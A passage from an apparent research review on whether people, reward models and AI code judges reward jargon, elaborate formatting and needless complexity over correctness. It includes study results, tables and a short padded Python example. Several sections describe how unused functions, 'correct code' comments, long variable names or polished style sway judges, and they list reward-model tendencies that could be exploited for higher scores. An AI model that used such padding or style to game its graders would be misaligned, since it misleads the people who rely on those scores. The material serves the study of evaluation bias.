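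Some experts explained ratings near the middle of the scale. One compared two programs for packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and slightly preferred the version that builds on stored answers to smaller problems. The conceptually simpler version tries every combination, which the expert considered a drawback because it soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows. Another expert compared two programs for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and favored the plain one. The alternative also computed some extra coefficients, and the expert wrote that "clarity and simplicity are usually preferable" when only the divisor is required. The published explanations come from a few pairs on which an expert and the model GPT-5 disagreed, so they may not be typical. Still, both judgments fit the definition of needless complexity, since the first expert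 accepted complexity that made the program faster and the second rejected complexity that did nothing they needed.

### Missing errors in polished answers

Both snippets in these pairs solve the problem, so the experiment can't show what happens when the elaborate program is wrong. A reviewer who dislikes complicated code may still approve a complicated program with a bug because the bug is harder to find. Preference data shows the same vote for the complicated program whether the rater prefers complicated code or missed a bug. Clearer instructions might change what raters favor, but raters who miss bugs need a better way to check the code.

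*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ChatGPT, is mostly about missed errors. The researchers put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. Models have since improved so much that these error rates no longer apply.

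The team also asked 12 programmers, nearly all of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Participants worked for 20 minutes on up to eight questions and could search the web and run code. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

The 77% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so if participants had ignored correctness, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. The figure is also based on only about 20 choices. Overall, participants rated the human answers as more correct (an average of 4.4 out of 5, against 3.2 for ChatGPT), more concise and more useful.

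Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had believed wrong answers. Seven of the 12 mentioned ChatGPT's logical and insightful explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Some liked its polite, well-structured language, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". A textbook manner arguably makes an answer look sophisticated, but being easy to read is the opposite of being complicated. Polish and apparent completeness misled these programmers. Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise, yet the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors in it, though with so few people they could easily have missed a real one.

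In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, developers choosing between pieces of code usually picked the correct one. They were much worse at judging security, which ordinary use of a program may never reveal. This suggests that people choose well when they can see the quality they are judging, although the result doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, built a website where a user makes a request and two anonymous models respond with code. The user can run, try out and edit both programs before voting for one. In one example, a user asks for a photo gallery website. Both models write code that looks reasonable, and it is hard to tell from reading it which is better. When the user runs the programs, one produces a working grid of high-resolution pictures and the other gives a worse result.

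In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. The team kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code had been run. Without a comparison group of people who voted without running the code, we can't tell how many votes changed because people ran it. The team did make this comparison for AI judges, and most of them agreed with the human voters more often when they had the results of running the code.

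Running code shows what a program does but not how it is built, so it can't correct a preference for needless complexity. The one-line string reversal and the class hierarchy both turn "hello" into "olleh". A voter who runs them would notice if one dropped a letter, but would otherwise have no new reason to prefer the shorter one. The votes may also reward visual polish, since an attractive web page can win regardless of the code behind it. BigCodeArena partly allows for this by letting voters judge maintainability separately, but that vote is optional.

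### Reviewing code written by AI

Reviewers now face a lot of AI-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release. If reviewers were easily impressed, this code should do well in review, because it tends to come with tidy descriptions and often passes its tests.

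Reviewers say they are more suspicious of complicated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automated tests. They were less willing when an AI had written the change, for all eight kinds of change in the survey. The drop was largest for refactors, which reorganize code without altering what it does. For refactors, 146 respondents rated the AI's change lower than a person's and 21 rated it higher, compared with 81 and 39 for added tests. This suspicion is well placed, because refactors can easily add needless structure to a program. But the reviewers were only reporting what they would do, and they may be less careful on a busy day.

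Studies of actual pull requests give some reason to think that reviewers overlook unnecessary code, but no sign that they like it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents produce significantly more redundant code than people do, because they write new code where they could have reused existing code. Reviewers nevertheless expressed less anger and disgust at AI pull requests than at human ones. The paper suggests that reviewers become less careful when code looks correct and passes its tests. They may also miss redundancy because noticing it requires remembering that a similar function exists elsewhere in the project, and nothing in the change itself points to that function.

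A reviewer's tone also does not reliably predict whether a pull request will be merged. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that negative comments were often about presentation, and that reviewers still merged some of the pull requests that received them. Pull requests with better-structured descriptions got faster responses but were not always merged. The responses may have been faster because those changes were simpler.

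*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that people accepted or rejected without comment. About 37% of them increased the program's cyclomatic complexity and only 3% reduced it. Adding complexity made no difference to a pull request's chances of acceptance. Reviewers may not have noticed the added complexity, or they may have thought it justified, since a new feature normally adds branches to the code. The study doesn't settle whether complex changes get less scrutiny than simple ones, because it included only pull requests that received no comments. It does show how complexity could build up through small changes, as Google's guidelines warn.

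The wider evidence is just as mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* lists studies that contradict one another on whether AI pull requests are larger than human ones, how often reviewers accept them and how much effort they take to review. Many of these studies use the same dataset but select different agents and projects from it. The paper also cites research in which developers judged code by its readability, plausibility or test results instead of its correctness, and it cites a trend toward approving changes with little checking.

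Reviewers are stricter when somebody asks them to look closely. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge many changes that had passed the tests. When they asked for revisions, they indicated whether the main reason was that the change failed at its task, broke other code or was too low in quality.

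The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainer would merge an AI's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The criteria include style and "scope discipline" as well as correctness and good tests. A model that delivers working code with an unrequested class hierarchy could therefore lose marks, which it wouldn't if it were graded on tests alone. Since the score combines all these criteria, a low score may have little to do with over-engineering.

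## Do reward models favor jargon and elaborate style more than people do?

The experiments with readers and programmers found that whether technical material impresses people depends on the reader, the text and the question. A reward model learns from many people's choices. It might learn their average taste, or it might treat jargon as a rough sign of quality because good answers in its training data happened to contain it. To find out which, researchers have to give people and reward models the same matched pairs.

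### Building pairs that differ only in jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous models. Each question was a single English sentence. GPT-4o answered it and then made a matched pair in two steps:

1. It rewrote its answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" for technically proficient readers.
2. It rewrote the jargon-laden version in simple language that a non-expert could follow.

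The pair consists of the results of these two steps and excludes the original answer. This is because a language model that adds jargon may also make other changes, such as tidying the grammar or leaving out a joke, and a judge who compared the original with the jargon version might be reacting to those. When both versions have been through the rewriter, most of these side effects appear in both and cancel out, though they may not cancel completely because the plain version has been through it twice.

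The team made similar sets of 100 pairs for length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each jargon pair. They were fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants, and had passed its screening test for AI tasks. Each person chose an answer or declared a tie, and gave a short reason. The team also gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data, and to three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

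For pair *i*, let Δsᵢ be the reward model's score for the jargon version minus its score for the plain one. Let Hᵢ be 1 if most of the raters preferred the jargon version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - H_i\,\big|$$

where 𝟙[·] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The two measures can come apart. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, people prefer the jargon version only in the first two and a model prefers it only in the last two. Both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree about four pairs, so miscalibration is 40%.

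### People disliked the jargon, and reward models were indifferent

The human raters chose the jargon version in 19 of the 91 pairs on which they reached a clear majority, a skew of 20.9%. The reward models' average skew was more than twice as high, at 47.5%, but they still chose the plain version slightly more than half the time. They therefore showed no overall preference for jargon, only a much weaker preference for plain writing than people had.

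The reward models' miscalibration on jargon was above 50%. If a model prefers jargon in a share *s* of pairs, people prefer it in a share *h*, and the two sets of choices are unrelated, they will disagree in a share s(1 − h) + (1 − s)h of pairs. With s = 0.475 and h = 0.209, this is about 49%. The reward models therefore matched the raters no better than unrelated choices would have. A model that always chose the plain version would have disagreed with people in only 20.9% of pairs.

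Some of this disagreement comes from the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only about a third of the jargon pairs, so a different three people would have reversed some verdicts. Because of this noise, even a model that matched people's typical preferences would show some miscalibration. The noise doesn't explain the gap in skew, because random votes would push the human figure toward 50%, closer to the models' figure.

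Reward models treated other kinds of elaboration differently. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. The AI judges also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness. They preferred flattering answers in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred them in about 50%.

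People chose the jargon version much less often than jargon's 54.4% win rate in the Skywork data would suggest. Majority voting explains part of the gap. If each rater independently picks the jargon version 30% of the time, a majority of three will pick it only about 22% of the time. But the difference between roughly 30% and 54.4% is still large. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice jargon more when nothing else distinguishes the answers, whereas in ordinary data it comes mixed with other differences. For example, a technical answer may also contain more knowledge. The low human figure fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that complete explanations became less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words.

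The training data may also explain the reward models' indifference. If jargon appears only slightly more often in winning answers than in losing ones, training on them should give a model at most a weak preference for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude more generally that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their data. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with being preferred at an average of 0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. Their conclusion fits length better than jargon, because the models' figure for jargon, 47.5%, is lower than the training data's 54.4%.

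It is unclear how far these results apply to tutoring. The questions were short and general, and the raters were crowd workers, not learners or subject experts. GPT-4o had written the jargon for technical readers, so the raters were partly judging answers meant for other people, and an engineer might have preferred some of them. Because both versions were supposed to have the same content, the experiment can't show whether jargon helps a wrong answer win.

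### Retraining on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to train the reward models to score jargon lower. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon, and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer. In every new pair, the preferred answer was therefore plain and the rejected one contained jargon. They trained the models on 750 of these counterexamples, plus 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

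The models' skew toward jargon fell by 25.8 points to about 22%, close to the human level. Miscalibration fell by 17.1 points, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 31. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Training on counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness together reduced jargon skew to just over 23% and lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

The models clearly improved in how often they choose jargon, but it is less clear that they learned when people object to it. With a skew of 22%, the formula for unrelated choices gives a miscalibration of 34%, which is about where the models ended up after a fall of 17 points from a little over 50%. Always choosing the plain version would still have matched people better. The models may also have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, because GPT-4o made both the counterexamples and the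 test pairs with the same instruction.

Training on counterexamples can also overcorrect. The reward models' preferences about lists were already close to people's, and after retraining against lists, their miscalibration on that feature rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though a change of that size could be due to chance. Jargon carries a similar risk in tutoring. A chemistry student has to learn what "hydrolysis" means at some point, and a reward model trained only on comparisons where the answer with technical terms loses might give a lower score to the answer that teaches the word.

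### When the elaborate answer is wrong

A reward model's preference for plain or technical wording matters less if the model reliably rejects wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench tests whether reward models do this when answers vary in length and Markdown formatting, with separate scores for mathematics and code.

GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the team kept one correct and one wrong answer, checking the mathematics against known solutions and the code with unit tests. This produced 529 pairs in mathematics and 228 in code. The answers were detailed and formatted in Markdown, as GPT-4o's usually were. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarized that version to make a concise one.

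One problem is to find the domain of tan(arccos(x²)), the values of x for which the expression is defined. The tangent is undefined at π/2, and arccos(x²) equals π/2 when x = 0, so the domain is every number from −1 to 1 except 0. The wrong solution starts from the correct condition, that arccos(x²) cannot equal π/2, but then rules out x² = 1 instead of x² = 0. In the most elaborate version, this error appears under the heading "Combining the conditions", after tidy sections on the two functions, so a reader who only skims the headings will miss it.

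Three styles for each answer allow nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model's hard accuracy is the share of correct choices, averaged over the three cells marked "hard". Guessing would score 50% in every cell. In the most lopsided hard cell for mathematics, correct solutions average 319 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrong ones average 720. The normal cells, where the styles match, are the baseline for testing the strong claim.

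These are some of the 2024 results, in percent:

| Reward model | Math, easy | Math, normal | Math, hard | Code, easy | Code, normal | Code, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.0 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 64.9 | 68.2 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 83.2 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 82.2 | 52.6 | 23.3 |

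The first model had the highest overall score of the nearly 40 that the team tested. In mathematics, it chose the wrong answer in 34% of pairs when the styles matched and in 72% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. This fits the strong claim in full, because an elaborate wrong answer usually beat a simpler correct one. In code, the model barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones even when the styles matched, so style decided many of the comparisons.

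Not every reward model behaved this way. Style made almost no difference to InternLM2's choices in mathematics, but in code its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 37.1% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. A few models tended to choose the simpler style in mathematics and were more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones. A reward model's bias toward elaborate answers can therefore depend on the subject, and a test on general chat may not predict how it will score algebra answers.

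Scoring correctness separately from wordiness doesn't help much if the reward model can't find the error. Nemotron gives separate scores for the two, and Liu and colleagues plotted them against each other. The correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones in the safety questions, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of correct and wrong answers largely overlapped.

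RM-Bench's concise solutions are summaries that may leave out steps a student would want, so a reward model that prefers the longer solution may be rewarding it for showing its work. That preference is reasonable when both solutions are correct, but it doesn't justify choosing a wrong solution over a correct one. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison. It shows that style led reward models to choose wrong answers, but people judging the same pairs quickly might have done no better.

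### Newer reward models

Scores on the hard pairs have risen a lot since 2024. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that can either choose between two answers immediately or reason in writing first. The table compares it with the 2024 leader and three reward models from Skywork's second series, whose scores appear in *Patterning in Practice* and *Open Rubric System* (2026). The figures cover all of the benchmark's subjects, including chat and safety.

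| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from normal to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 28.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 23.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, with reasoning (2026) | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 0.4 |

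The last column best measures the effect of style because it excludes errors a model would have made anyway. For the best models, the effect is small or close to zero. In the Skywork series, it is larger for the smallest model, so a developer who picks a small reward model to save money may get more of the old bias.

Written reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the model by Wu and colleagues shows no overall preference for elaborate style. When it answers without reasoning first, it scores 79.4 on easy pairs, 80.1 on normal ones and 81.5 on hard ones, so style sways it no more than when it reasons. Reasoning mainly helps it find errors, raising its average accuracy from 75.7 to 89.4 in mathematics and from 64.9 to 75.8 in code. These averages could still hide opposite style preferences in different subjects. Code remains the weaker subject, with about one wrong choice in four even with reasoning.

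Training data probably matters a lot. *Patterning in Practice* describes a nine-billion-parameter reward model trained on the older Skywork collection, which was also used to train the models in the jargon experiment. It scored 42.4 on the hard pairs, and a correction method raised this to 52.6. One of the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored 42.1. Their findings therefore describe a generation of reward models that newer ones far outperform at resisting length and formatting. Since RM-Bench doesn't vary jargon, we can't tell from the newer scores whether newer models are still indifferent to it.

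### Bold type and lists

The jargon experiment suggests that reward models don't always exaggerate the preferences in their training data, but they can greatly exaggerate a preference for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold type, removed only the pattern, and had AI judges and reward models choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each pattern and counted ties as half a win.

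GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. For the reward model FsfairX, the figures were 95.5% and 68.5%. Bold type doesn't make an answer more accurate, though it may make it easier to skim. The study also gives examples in which such formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

Correcting other biases did not reliably correct the bias toward formatting. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several known biases, but not those for formatting. Compared with FsfairX, its preference for bold type fell to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose to 84%. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several aspects of content, showed almost no preference for lists (50.5%) but chose bold type 98% of the time.

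Zhang and colleagues found that people like formatting too, though usually less than GPT-4 does. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones contained bold type. In a collection of GPT-4's choices, the shares were 42.8% and 16.8%. This is weaker evidence than the paired tests because people and GPT-4 judged different answers. Stronger models, whose answers would have won anyway, may also have used bold type more often.

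The team also measured how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They removed every example containing bold type or lists from a set of preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. The model showed almost no preference for lists, choosing them 51.0% of the time. That rose to 77.5% when 0.7% of the training data consisted of pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one. The same proportion of pairs favoring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88.0%.

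So little data probably had such a large effect because every added pair favored the pattern and nothing else distinguished the two answers. The Skywork data favors jargon much less consistently, since the answer with more jargon loses 45.6% of the time and the answers also differ in other ways. This would explain how a reward model can learn a strong preference for bold type from a few hundred examples and no preference for jargon from many more. A small group of raters who always preferred technical wording could therefore have a large influence if their pairs differed in little else.

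### A reward model that rewards directness

Tests with matched pairs can only find preferences that somebody thought to look for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model had scored one answer above another. Another model then edited the answers to test each reason. For "uses bullet points", it added bullet points to the lower-scoring answer and removed them from the higher-scoring one. A reason passed if adding the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

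One of the main patterns in the summarized reasons for RM-Mistral-7B was a preference for answers that respond to the request "plainly and upfront" with little commentary or embellishment. Another reward model, FsfairX, scored a short, organized answer about mixing red and blue paint above a chatty one, and adding conversational padding to the short answer lowered its score by 3.3 points. These results are evidence against the idea that reward models always prefer more elaborate answers.

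This evidence is fairly weak, though. The same study lists six tendencies of RM-Mistral-7B that a model could exploit for higher scores, including padding and "polished prestige style". The example of polish changes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The findings don't contradict each other, because a reward model can give higher scores to both direct openings and formal wording. But the study doesn't measure which preference is stronger, and only about 43 to 45% of the proposed reasons for this model passed the check in both directions. On RM-Bench, RM-Mistral-7B was also among the models most easily misled by elaborate wrong answers in mathematics and code.

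One of its examples is a rare comparison of two wrong answers that differ in elaboration. The problem was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One answer stated only that v = 4, with 95% confidence. The other worked through numbered steps, made an error in the first, and concluded that v = 24. The worked answer scored 4.81 and the bare one 2.39, a gap that means the worked answer would be preferred about 92% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a step-by-step explanation to the bare answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the worked answer lowered its score by 3.6.

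A teacher might also give the worked solution more credit because its steps show where the student went wrong. The steps don't help a learner who misses the error, and that learner may trust v = 24 more because it came with a derivation.

He and colleagues also retrained three reward models on counterexamples, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of tricks for gaming reward models, RM-Mistral-7B's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7 with the counterexamples and to 76.2 with ordinary data, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting the biases. In the benchmark's style category, ordinary data did at least as well as the counterexamples for all three models. Bharadwaj and colleagues had no such control, so some of their 17.1-point improvement may have come from extra training of any kind.

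## Do AI judges pass wrong code more often when it looks elaborate?

Unit tests can show whether a program works, but somebody has to write them. A developer without tests can show an AI judge the task and the program and ask whether the program is correct. In RM-Bench, elaborate style led several reward models to choose wrong code over correct code. An AI judge might do better because it can work through a program in writing before giving a verdict.

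### Adding functions that do nothing

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site. They took 200 beginner problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) and randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The incorrect programs ran but gave wrong answers. The team removed all comments and asked six AI judges from 2024 and early 2025 to reason about each program and then call it correct or incorrect.

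They repeated this after making six changes, none of which affects what a program does. One of them, which they call "illusory complexity", adds a function that the program never uses. For example, one contest problem asks how long a group of people needs to travel through six cities, using five vehicles in turn. Each leg takes a minute and a vehicle leaves every minute, so the smallest vehicle sets the pace. A padded solution could look like this:

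```python
def is_prime(k):
    if k < 2:
        return False
    for d in range(2, int(k ** 0.5) + 1):
        if k % d == 0:
            return False
    return True

people = int(input())
smallest = min(int(input()) for _ in range(5))
print((people + smallest - 1) // smallest + 4)
```

The last three lines solve the problem, and the rest is unrelated. Moon and colleagues took the unused functions from correct solutions to other contest problems. In one example, a judge accepted a correct solution to the travel problem but rejected it after the researchers added an unused function.

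The table shows how far each change moved the judges' accuracy, averaged over all judges and languages and ignoring direction. The figures for the "correct code" and expert comments are calculated from the full results.

| Change to the program | Average shift (points) | Usual effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Comment saying "correct code" | 16.2 | More lenient |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 15.3 | Stricter |
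| Comment saying a beginner wrote it | 5.6 | Stricter |
| Variable names replaced with 24 random letters | 4.3 | More lenient |
| One unused function | 3.1 | No consistent direction |
| Comment saying an expert wrote it | 1.7 | Slightly more lenient for some judges |

Adding a single unused function affected the judges much less than adding a two-word comment. The function made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, raising its acceptance of correct programs in all five languages and of wrong ones in four, while GPT-4o mostly became stricter. Averaged over all six judges, acceptance fell by 1.4 points for correct programs and rose by 1.4 points for wrong ones, so the function made the judges slightly less accurate but no more lenient overall.

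More unused functions had a clearer effect. Moon and colleagues tested up to eight, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Python programs:

| Unused functions | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% | 31% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% | 35% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 32% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% | 37% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 55.1% | 38% |
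| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% | 37% |

The judge rejected 63.5% of wrong programs without unused functions, but only 46.7% of those with eight. The last column is based on equal numbers of correct and wrong programs. Without padding, wrong programs make up 36.5/(36.5 + 79.7), or about 31%, of those the judge accepts. With eight unused functions, the share is 53.4/(53.4 + 89.3), or about 37%. A developer who relied on this judge would get more bad code, but the increase is smaller than the rise in the false positive rate suggests, because the judge also accepted more correct programs.

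This result may not extend to other judges. Of the judges tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash had most consistently become more lenient when a single unused function was added. GPT-4o had mostly become stricter, and we don't know how eight functions would have affected it.

### A more lenient judge

Padding could raise the false positive rate by hiding errors or by making the judge readier to accept anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. It measures how well a judge tells correct programs from wrong ones by

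$$d' = z(\text{share of correct accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong accepted})$$

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For the plain programs, d′ is 0.83 − (−0.35), or about 1.18. With eight unused functions it is 1.24 − 0.08, or about 1.16. The judge was almost as good at telling the programs apart as before, but it had lowered its standard for acceptance by about 0.4 standard deviations.

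The judge accepted 89.3% of padded correct programs and 79.7% of plain ones. Padding also raised the acceptance rate for wrong programs, by 17 percentage points, which is the best evidence here that elaboration alone can win approval.

The judge still accepts plain correct programs more often than padded wrong ones, at rates of 79.7% and about 53%. Moon and colleagues didn't ask it to choose between two programs, but we can estimate the results by assuming that its verdicts on the two are independent. It would accept only the correct program in 37% of pairs, only the padded wrong one in 11%, and give both the same verdict, a tie, in 52%. With a plain wrong program instead, the figures would be 51%, 7% and 42%. Padding would therefore mostly produce ties in pairs where the judge would otherwise have accepted only the correct program. A developer who broke ties at random would end up with noticeably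 more wrong programs, but this doesn't support the strong claim that judges favor complexity over correctness.

Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped only a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at least three tests for each problem and reasoned about how the program would handle them, without running any code. Adding one unused function still raised its acceptance of wrong Python programs by 5.2 points, compared with 6.7 under the ordinary prompt. The test-writing prompt also lowered its overall accuracy on unpadded programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

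### Is it complexity or length?

Adding eight unused functions made the Python programs more than five times as long, and Moon and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length. The added functions were also good code, taken from programs that solved the problems they were written for, so a judge's scores might reflect the general quality of the code instead of its length or complexity.

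Other research suggests that length explains at least part of the effect for Gemini models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of general answers in which the longer one added only filler. Positive scores meant a preference for the longer answer, and zero meant no preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges usually chose it. Gemini and GPT-4o differed in the same direction as they had over unused functions, although these answers weren't code.

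The results with random variable names are harder to explain by length. Moon and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python programs whose variable names had between one and 48 random letters. Single-letter names made the judge stricter, but two-letter names made it more lenient, and longer names even more so. With 24-letter names, it accepted 48.2% of the wrong programs instead of 36.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 19.3% to 31.0%.

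Moon and colleagues suggest that judges take longer names as a sign of abstraction or sophistication. But judges may also miss mistakes because meaningless names make a program harder to follow. In one of their examples, the judge's reasoning went wrong after the renaming. When the code instead included a comment endorsing it, the judge reasoned soundly but still gave the wrong verdict.

A later study supports the idea that renaming makes code harder for some models to follow. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on what short programs do when they run. GPT-5.2 answered 99% correctly with the original programs and about 76% after the researchers renamed the variables. Its accuracy fell by a similar amount when they rewrote the code without changing its meaning. Most other models lost only a few points. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5.2 on the original programs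 but was less sensitive to the changes. If a judge accepts a program because it can't follow the code, a prompt that warns against being impressed probably won't help.

### Calling an answer detailed

Changing only what a judge is told about a program avoids the problem of length, because the code stays the same. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with 5,352 pairs of answers from a coding benchmark. Each pair had a correct and an incorrect answer to the same task, which was to write code, repair code or write a unit test. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an unspecified GPT model. Each judge was told to work out its own answer before choosing the better one in the pair.

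The researchers tested 12 possible sources of bias. One was the order of the answers, and most of the others were notes in the prompt. The note about length described the first answer as "an extended, highly detailed response" and the second as concise and to the point, regardless of whether this was true. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct program on the 2,103 pairs about writing code.

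| Judge | Correct program first, no note | Correct program first, called detailed | Wrong program first, no note | Wrong program first, called detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.5% | 57.6% | 75.4% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 61.0% | 30.4% | 44.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT | 80.0% | 70.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

All three judges chose a program less often when the note called it detailed. The effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was strong enough to reverse its tendency to choose whichever program came first. The note lowered accuracy when it described a correct program, but it raised the two Qwen models' accuracy when it described a wrong one. We would expect the opposite from judges that reward elaboration.

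Other notes had the opposite effect. When the first program was correct, the GPT judge's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.9% if the note credited that program with "detailed step-by-step reasoning", and to 89.2% if the note called it a revision edited for clarity and correctness. When the first program was wrong, the revision note cut Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy from 44.3% to 16.8%. A note about rich formatting and trivia made the GPT judge less likely to choose the first program. The judges seem to have chosen a program more often when the note suggested careful work and less often when it suggested padding.

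We can learn little from these results about how the judges would react to elaborate code itself. Each note described both answers, so a judge may have favored the program described as concise rather than penalized the one described as detailed. Whoever wrote the prompt also wrote the notes, and a judge has some reason to trust the person instructing it. If a colleague says that one program is a corrected version of an earlier draft, that is evidence in its favor.

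### Do judges penalize needless complexity?

Moon and colleagues asked their judges only whether the code was correct, so an unused function should have made no difference. A developer who also cares about maintenance wants a judge to flag the function, as human code reviewers often do.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, tested AI judges of code. They had language models alter good programs in specified ways and checked the results with unit tests. Some of the altered programs still worked correctly but contained code that could never run, deeper nesting, duplicated code or poor variable names. An experienced programmer then scored all 1,962 programs from 0 to 5 by how much work they needed before release. Working programs with flaws got 3 or 4, and only those that needed no work got 5.

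The judges used the same scale, so their instructions asked them to mark such flaws down, but they could hardly tell the flawed working programs from the clean ones. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. The judges scored between 5% and 15%. Simple formulas that compare a program's text with a reference solution did better, at 25% to 33%. This is a little unfair to the judges, because the formulas had a good program to compare with, and making a program worse usually makes it less like the reference.

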